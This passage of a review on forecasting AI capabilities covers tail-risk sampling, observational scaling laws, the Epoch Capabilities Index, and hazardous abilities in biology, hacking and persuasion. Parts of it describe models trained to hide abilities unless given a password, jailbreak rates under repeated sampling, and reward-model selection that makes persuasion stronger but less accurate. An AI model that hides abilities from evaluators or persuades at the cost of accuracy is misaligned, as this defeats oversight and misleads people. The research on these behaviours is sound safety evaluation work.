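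*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples. The method alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for how much more likely the change made each answer. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The paper also reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that failure estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That may be enough for common failures, but so few samples would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 tries and give an estimate of zero.

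Angell and colleagues also successfully forecast the worst case on unseen queries. But the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

The forecast fails when real queries include a rare, more dangerous kind that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built such a case, a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 later prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The forecast can also fail with ordinary users. When the harmful behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested on real prompts marked as toxic. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest risks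 lie on a line, which cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password game.

All these experiments mainly measure how often a model's refusals fail. A model can refuse reliably while having a dangerous ability, or answer every request confidently but wrongly, so the method complements a forecast of ability but cannot replace one.

### What a hazardous task would require

No one appears to have published a test of Snell and colleagues' method, or of PassUntil, on a hazardous task across models of different sizes. The nearest case for fine-tuning is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before OpenAI released the parameters of its gpt-oss model, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI's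 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it did not reach the company's High level in either area. A developer can use this kind of test to estimate how capable a determined person could make one model. To make a forecast, the developer would also need to test a series of models, with several amounts of fine-tuning for each.

Such a series of fine-tuning runs would create the hazard it is meant to predict, since every successful run produces a more dangerous model. Testing a safe proxy avoids this. The proxy could be practice puzzles instead of attacks on real networks, or laboratory work with a harmless organism. But a proxy gives the right date only if the real ability appears at about the same loss, which needs separate evidence. Hacking puzzles can also be graded exactly, by checking whether the solver found a hidden piece of text, whereas nobody can carry out 100,000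 laboratory protocols to grade them.

A low score is also misleading if the model has the ability but the testers failed to bring it out. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) compares scores of 29%, 40%, 72% and 95% on one collection of hacking puzzles. The models and the selection of puzzles also differed, so better prompts and tools explain only part of the range. Still, anyone who fitted a trend to the scores from the weaker setups could have predicted that the skill would arrive later than it did. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore gives separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation.

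Elicitation also has to match what an attacker could do later. METR (2024) recommends starting with basic elicitation, then judging which of the remaining failures a little more work would fix. Evaluators can then estimate what the model could do with those fixes without having to make them all.

Fine-tuning is better than prompting at detecting abilities that a model hides. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to act much weaker than they are unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. This method may be unreliable when good demonstrations are unavailable, for instance because the model is more capable than the people who would write them. Repeated sampling doesn't help with a model that consistently underperforms, since it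 can fail on all of 100,000 attempts.

A developer who uses any of these signals as an alarm also needs to know how often it gives false alarms. Howe points out that measuring this requires training runs in which the ability never appears, while a leading company usually has only one run of its largest model. Howe proposes deliberately creating runs without the ability, by removing the training data it depends on or blocking the part of the network it needs.

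## Can the trend be fitted on models that others have released?

Researchers can fit trends on released models, an approach called observational scaling. They have used these trends to predict a new model's scores on hard tests quite well from its scores on easier ones. The trends are less reliable for forecasting from training compute, because leading companies rarely disclose their compute and outsiders have to guess it. Observational scaling matters to governments and independent researchers, who can seldom afford to train a series of models themselves.

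### A few factors behind many scores

Models from different developers do not fall on one curve, because some developers get much better models than others from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by assuming that a few underlying abilities determine a model's scores on every test. Developers then differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. The method has four steps:

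1. Collect scores on standard tests. Ruan and colleagues used eight benchmarks and 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2.
2. Extract common factors by principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third is mainly programming.
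3. Relate each factor to compute within a family, using S = θ × log C + ν. S is the factor, C is the training compute, and θ and ν are constants for that family. For the first factor, the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family whose models had comparable training.
4. Predict a harder test with Score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the S-shaped curve from earlier sections, and the constants are the same for all families.

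In this invented example there is a single factor, family B needs ten times as much compute as family A to reach the same value of it, and the hard test follows σ(2 × (S − 3)):

| Training compute (FLOP) | Family A: factor | Family A: hard test | Family B: factor | Family B: hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2 | 12% | 1 | 2% |
| 10²⁴ | 3 | 50% | 2 | 12% |
| 10²⁵ | 4 | 88% | 3 | 50% |

The two families' scores fall on separate curves when plotted against compute but on a single curve when plotted against the factor. Someone with only the two weaker models of family B could therefore use family A to predict where B's scores will start to climb. Ruan and colleagues also use the factors to express each model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This is a version of effective compute based on test scores instead of loss.

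### Tests on stronger models

To check the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of the other 30. They tested it on subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The factors predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did, often when the models used in the fit scored only slightly above chance. For the two arithmetic tasks, the usual cutoff left many models with nearly perfect scores in the fit, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and removed the GSM8K mathematics test from the inputs.

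"Observational Scaling Laws" published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models. The curves remained accurate, even for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained with about 450 times as much compute as the usual cutoff for models used in the fit.

That figure overstates how far the forecast reached. The inputs included the new model's own scores on the standard tests, so nobody could have made the prediction before the model existed. In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues revised the paper to stress that their predictions start from benchmark scores rather than training compute. A forecast for a planned model would first have to predict the model's factors from compute, using earlier models of the same family. The forecast would be wrong if the developer changed the training recipe.

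The method is still useful for deciding which new models need expensive testing. Ruan and colleagues tried it on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two benchmarks made up of tasks that require a series of actions. They held out the top tenth of models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The method accurately predicted the held-out scores from models that scored more than ten points lower. Scores on the programming test HumanEval were an especially important input for both benchmarks. The predictions are encouraging, but one or two held-out models per benchmark is a very small sample.

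### Forecasts for the start of 2026

In early 2025, Apollo Research compared six ways of forecasting how well AI agents would do. It started from either training compute or release date, and predicted the score either directly or by first predicting the first principal component or an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess. For language models, they are based on people choosing the better of two models' answers, and a model rated 400 points above another should win about ten times as often as it loses.

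Apollo Research tested the methods by fitting them to older models and predicting newer ones. For its actual forecasts it chose the route from release date to Elo rating to test score. These were its predictions for January 2026:

| Test | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 55% | 66% |

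It also forecast 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, slightly below Apollo Research's higher forecast, which assumed strong elicitation. Apollo had warned that its forecasts might instead be too low, because they left out recent gains from inference compute. One score from a company that chose its own tools is a weak check, but the forecast was fairly accurate for one made most of a year ahead.

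The chosen method does not use training compute. It assumes that whatever raised Elo ratings in the past, including bigger budgets and better techniques, will continue at the same pace. It therefore cannot predict what would happen if compute grew more slowly, or what a particular training run will produce.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are poor material for long trends because models soon reach the top. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing published research on which AI systems went from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The formula is

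Score = σ(a × (M − D))

M is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope, a, is high if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Fitting adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is σ(1.60) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. The table adds three other models and an invented harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4:

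| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 88% | 11% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

WinoGrande barely separates the last two models, while the harder benchmark barely registers the first. Together they cover the whole range.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same method to newer data and combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time.

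That link makes a rough check possible. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Extended to eight months after GPT-5, this trend predicts a capability of about 3.02, which their formula converts to a time horizon of about 12 hours. Mythos Preview came out then, in April 2026, and Anthropic reports that METR found its time horizon to be at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The trend's prediction was somewhat low, but not far off.

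### How the index gives a sixfold gain in efficiency

Ho and colleagues also used the capability scores to estimate how quickly training methods improve. They assumed that

M = k × ln C + b

C is the training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Finding k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Three families had enough data, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k across these families was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

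They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the leading ones. To keep capability constant while b rises by 0.297, k × ln C has to fall by 0.297. The compute needed therefore shrinks each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on k. It is fourfold with Llama 2's k of 0.20 and about twentyfold with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better methods have to account for more of the progress. Across the three families, plausible gains range from none to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

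The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the switch to transformers helped large models far more than small ones. And b includes the effect of anything that raises scores without adding training compute, such as longer reasoning when the model answers. The sixfold figure therefore doesn't measure how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given pretraining loss.

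### The faster rise since 2024

According to Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, the best score on the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI fitted the two trend lines to only the 17 models that set a new record. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024.

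This kind of method can also detect speed-ups that did not happen. When Ho and colleagues ran theirs on simulated data with steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, they also found a break in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold increase they required to count it as an acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well each predicted later data, for the ECI and three other measures. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was a pair of separate lines, with reasoning models starting higher than the others and improving two to three times as fast. (A later section covers why reasoning models left the old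 trend.)

This also helps to explain why the estimated range for the break ends before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The earlier analysis forced its two lines to meet. If reasoning models began with a jump, a steeper line through their scores would cross the old line before those models appeared.

The fourth measure, the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. Models taking it get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so the test could have missed a change. Still, Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on abilities that are harder to check, such as giving good advice in a laboratory, may not have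 accelerated as much.

### Guesses about compute

Any claim about what compute produces needs compute figures, and companies usually keep these secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 reports. The notes to Epoch AI's data explain where some of the public estimates come from:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Published tokens and chip hours, and the parameters used per token |
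| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (range 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵) | Limited public information |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Amodei's remark that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars, plus assumed chip prices |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Its benchmark scores |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (range 2 to 20 × 10²⁵) | A separate estimate |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | A slide from the launch, plus assumptions about reinforcement learning |

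The GPT-4o estimate can't be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the scores were used to produce it.

The range of compute estimates for GPT-5 alone greatly changes the estimated gain from better methods. By Ho and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 is 1.05 units more capable than GPT-4. With no improvement in methods, that gap would take e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520 times the compute. By the table's central estimates, compute rose only about threefold, so methods would account for the remaining 165-fold gain over 2.4 years, or about eightfold a year. The low end of GPT-5's range gives 14-fold a year, and the high end gives fivefold.

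The errors may also be mostly overestimates, since Kaplan, like McCandlish, wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated Claude's compute. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the calculated rate of improvement would not change. But if the estimates were accurate at first and became three times too high over two years, the true yearly gain from methods would be √3 times the calculated gain, or about tenfold instead of sixfold. An outsider who overestimates compute will also overestimate how large a training run dangerous abilities require.

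### What the benchmarks leave out

The factors and the index summarise correlations between scores, which may not hold when developers change what they train for. Suppose models good at mathematics have usually also been good at hacking. If a company then trains a model heavily on mathematics questions, the model's general factor will rise, and a forecast based on that factor will predict better hacking even if the model has learned nothing about it. The reverse error, which is more dangerous, would occur if a company trained a model specifically for hacking. The general factor would hardly move, so the forecast would miss the improvement. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not account for benchmark questions leaking into the training data, which would raise some scores without any gain in ability.

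Models already show signs of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability would predict, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found a second factor, which he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A single capability score doesn't show this difference, which matters because coding skill is more important than vision for automating AI research.

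The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which has diverged from Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end. Todd would watch Anthropic's version more closely for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Ho and colleagues point out that the grouping of results matters too, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information.

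The size of a step on the scale also depends on an assumption. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this holds only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. A different curve could keep the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them, which would change the size of any acceleration.

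The biggest problem with a new test of a dangerous ability may be that almost every model fails it. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. Suppose GPT-5 scores 1% on such a test. If the slope is 5, the formula puts the test's difficulty 0.92 units above GPT-5's capability, and the leading models, improving by 0.55 units a year, would reach 50% in about 20 months. If the slope is 2, the gap is 2.30 units and they would take just over four years. A single score of 1% is equally consistent with both slopes, and the slope only becomes clear once some models begin to succeed.

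## Do hazardous abilities follow the same curves?

Among ordinary language models, scores on tests of hazardous knowledge rise with training compute and general ability about as reliably as scores on harmless tests. But this relation depends on how developers train their models, because they can remove hazardous knowledge without reducing compute, and post-training can improve a hazardous ability more than a tenfold increase in compute would. In biology, models with high scores have also provided less practical help than experts expected.

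### Tests of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its questions are fairly harmless but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated how closely WMDP scores follow general ability.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 common benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, much as Ruan and colleagues did. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as the measure of general ability. They then ranked the models by general ability and by WMDP score and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties, this is

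ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.90. Ren and colleagues did the same with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate as 6ND.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
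| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The paper prints these numbers with a minus sign because it counts a lower WMDP score as safer. The relation is strong compared with that among ordinary ability benchmarks, which had an average correlation of only 0.675 with one another. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because a composite of 12 tests contains less noise than a single test.

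A rank correlation doesn't show the shape of the curve, however. Five models that score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% in order of ability have a correlation of 1, and so do five that score 25, 26, 27, 28 and 80%. The sample also ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B. Models are easier to rank correctly over such a wide range than among the leading models, which differ much less.

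Small samples are another problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models' MMLU scores with how often they recognised an AI agent's harmless behaviour as harmless. The correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models but only 0.16 for 20.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, where blind guessing would score 25%. Some of the improvement with scale may therefore come from models getting better at exploiting such patterns.

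Compute also poorly predicts whether an attacker can extract a model's hazardous knowledge. In Ren and colleagues' data, resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated only weakly with compute (−0.09 to −0.23).

### Persuasion

Researchers have measured persuasion against scale more thoroughly than any other hazardous ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) notes that some companies' safety policies consider it alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Measuring it requires human subjects, because the score is how far people's opinions move.

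Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults. The models wrote short messages arguing for positions on 10 political issues. Participants read one message and rated their agreement with the position, while a control group gave its opinion without reading anything. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

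Gain in points = 1.26 × ln(N₂/N₁)

A model ten times as large therefore gains 2.9 points. If the developer increases the training text in proportion to the model, ten times the compute makes the model only 3.2 times as large, and the gain is 1.45 points.

The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tried other curves, and an S-shaped one fitted somewhat better. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result, the average error was 1.40 with the S-shaped curve and 1.47 with the logarithmic one. The two curves are hard to tell apart within the data, but they give very different forecasts of how much more persuasive larger models will be than one with 300 billion parameters:

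| Size of the future model | Gain on the logarithmic curve | Gain on the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion parameters | 2.9 points | Less than 1 point |
| 30 trillion parameters | 5.8 points | 1.25 points |

Larger models wrote more coherently and more reliably argued for their assigned side, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant effect of size after adjusting for this. The curve may flatten because the leading models already had perfect marks for coherence and staying on topic, and so could not improve further in that way. But the adjusted analysis was exploratory, and the models wrote only single messages.

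In a conversation, a model can respond to objections. In a second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. A month later, between 36 and 42% of its effect remained.

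Across the 17 base models the researchers compared for scale, ten times the compute added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. The paper calls its measure effective compute, but for the open models it is just 6ND. The gain was 1.83 points among models that they had trained for chat in the same way. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the gain was 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85, which is too wide to show whether scale still mattered.

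Other changes often added more. The right-hand column below shows how much extra compute would produce the same gain at 1.59 points per tenfold increase:

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 | 1.9 times |
| Prompting it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 | 29 times |
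| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 160 times |

The larger equivalents are rough because the slope is uncertain and may not continue that far. The last row compares two versions of GPT-4o thought to be equal in scale, so the difference probably comes from post-training.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times as much training compute by outside estimates. The reward model added less to commercial models, 0.63 points on average.

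More compute improved persuasion fairly steadily, but forecasts based on compute alone would have missed the larger gains from prompting and post-training. More persuasive models generally made more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points in persuasion. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### Removing knowledge without reducing compute

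The correlations in *Safetywashing* come from models mostly trained on broad collections of text. O'Brien and colleagues changed the text while keeping the compute the same. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model. They trained the baseline model on all the text. For the filtered models, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from dual-use biology papers. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and they repeated some of the remaining text to make up the difference.

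The filtered models did about as well as the baseline on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. But they scored around chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that measures the probability of each answer separately. A forecaster who knew only the models' compute and general ability would have expected the filtered models to have the same hazardous knowledge as the baseline.

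Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering training data changes with scale. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical text as a stand-in for hazardous text, because models this small are too weak to show a dangerous ability. Removing whole documents raised the largest model's loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens raised the loss further, to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute.

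Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute in filtered models than in unfiltered ones. The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the figure probably relies on extending the baseline curve below the smallest model.

Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that was filtered out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 305 million tokens of biology text, and the filtered models still resisted relearning better than models protected only by post-training. But *DETER* (2026) describes a filtered model with about a billion parameters that needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to reach an unfiltered model's loss on such text. Training the model against medical knowledge during pretraining raised the number needed to 2.09 million, which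 is still 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining. The two studies used different measures, and a model may learn to predict the style of medical articles sooner than it learns to answer questions about biology.

A filtered model can also use information it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. But if they are that easy to find, a person could find them without the model, so the model adds less.

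Filtering may work less well for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, but much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing malware and collections of working attacks from Beam's training data. Beam still showed competent, though limited, autonomous hacking ability on a set of 50 puzzles. The effect of the filtering is unknown because there was no unfiltered Beam for comparison.

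### Models trained on biological data

Some models learn from protein sequences or genomes instead of ordinary text. All of their training compute goes towards biology, so they could plausibly reach some hazardous abilities with far less compute than a general language model. Raman and colleagues warn that focusing on the most advanced general models can lead people to neglect these smaller, specialised tools. *BioTIER* (2026) describes the Global Risk Index from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which instead assesses biological tools by their capabilities, misuse potential, accessibility and technological maturity.

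The difference in compute is hard to measure. A language model that explains an experiment and a protein model that proposes a sequence do different jobs, so a comparison needs a task both can attempt. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models can solve some sequence benchmarks using simple features such as sequence length. A small model might get a high score without a useful understanding of biology, and we would underestimate the compute needed for a hazardous ability.

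The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, also filtered their training data, leaving out some viral genomes. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Black and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improves some of the model's dual-use abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so we can't directly measure how much ability the filtering removed.

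The same paper describes a technique that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of the network during training. The developer can then delete that part and keep two versions, a complete one for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. Both versions come from the same training run, so they have the same compute figure even though they differ in hazardous knowledge.

### Hacking scores over time

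The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems, and its results cover hacking, biology and chemistry. The charts in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* plot performance against date, and no published study appears to fit these scores to training compute or the ECI.

The institute sorts hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a task meant for someone with more than ten years of experience. It estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months.

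The institute shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length grows 5.9-fold in a year, up from 2.8-fold under the old estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend. The institute could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. As with the loss charts of OpenAI and Anthropic, the cause can't be determined from the dates alone.

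Measured progress also depends on the choice of task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on hacking puzzles but significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Someone who tracked only the puzzles might have missed some of the improvement.

Compute used after training also affects the scores. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that less than $36 of compute could improve an agent's performance on hacking puzzles by more than 40%. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the institute has also found that scores rise with the run-time budget.

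### From high scores to practical help

In biology, models outscored experts on written tests some time ago. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than that. The institute says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

Models also help people with written work. The institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with access to leading models as for those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

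Most published studies of this kind include only written or computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 novices and eight benchmarks, all completed on a computer.

In the laboratory trial described earlier, Hong and colleagues tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They chose models that did well on biology benchmarks and used them without the usual safety filters. The AI group had its largest advantage over the internet group in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%, and did so about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

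Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, roughly two and five times the actual shares, respectively. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is reasonable evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Benchmark questions use expert language, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner cannot describe. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups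 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

Stronger models or better-trained users could do better. But the trial was easier than a real project because it provided a laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. A forecaster would need similar trials with weaker and stronger models to learn how practical help changes as scores rise.

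### Why cyber, AI research and biology differ

Hacking and AI research are close to what developers already train for. Companies want models that write and test software, and those skills also help with finding security holes and running machine-learning experiments. Ruan and colleagues found that a programming test was especially useful for predicting scores on agent tasks, so general trends should predict these two hazards better than most. But these abilities can improve quickly whenever developers improve their coding products, even if pretraining compute stays the same.

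Hacking and AI research abilities lead to harm in different ways. A hacking agent can act directly on computers, although defenders can fix the vulnerabilities it would use. A model that does AI research needs computing capacity to test its ideas, so it could speed up work far more at a company with many chips than at a small laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. Such tasks are only part of AI research, which also involves choosing which experiments to run.

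Biological harm depends more on things outside the model. General ability predicts hazardous knowledge in ordinary language models, but a developer can filter out much of that knowledge, and someone who has it still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Access to these can change even if the model doesn't. For instance, if a commercial laboratory agreed to carry out the difficult steps, a customer could succeed with advice that was little use to the novices in the trial.

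## How do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning change the prediction?

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so the loss alone predicts ability less well than it did before reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers can extrapolate the gains from reinforcement learning if the training recipe stays the same, but published tests extend only to two or three times the compute used to fit the trend. A model's score also depends on how much compute it may use on each task, so a forecast has to specify that amount.

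### How developers make a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, often thousands of tokens long. To make one, a developer takes a pretrained model and gives it reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup. In outline, each round has four steps:

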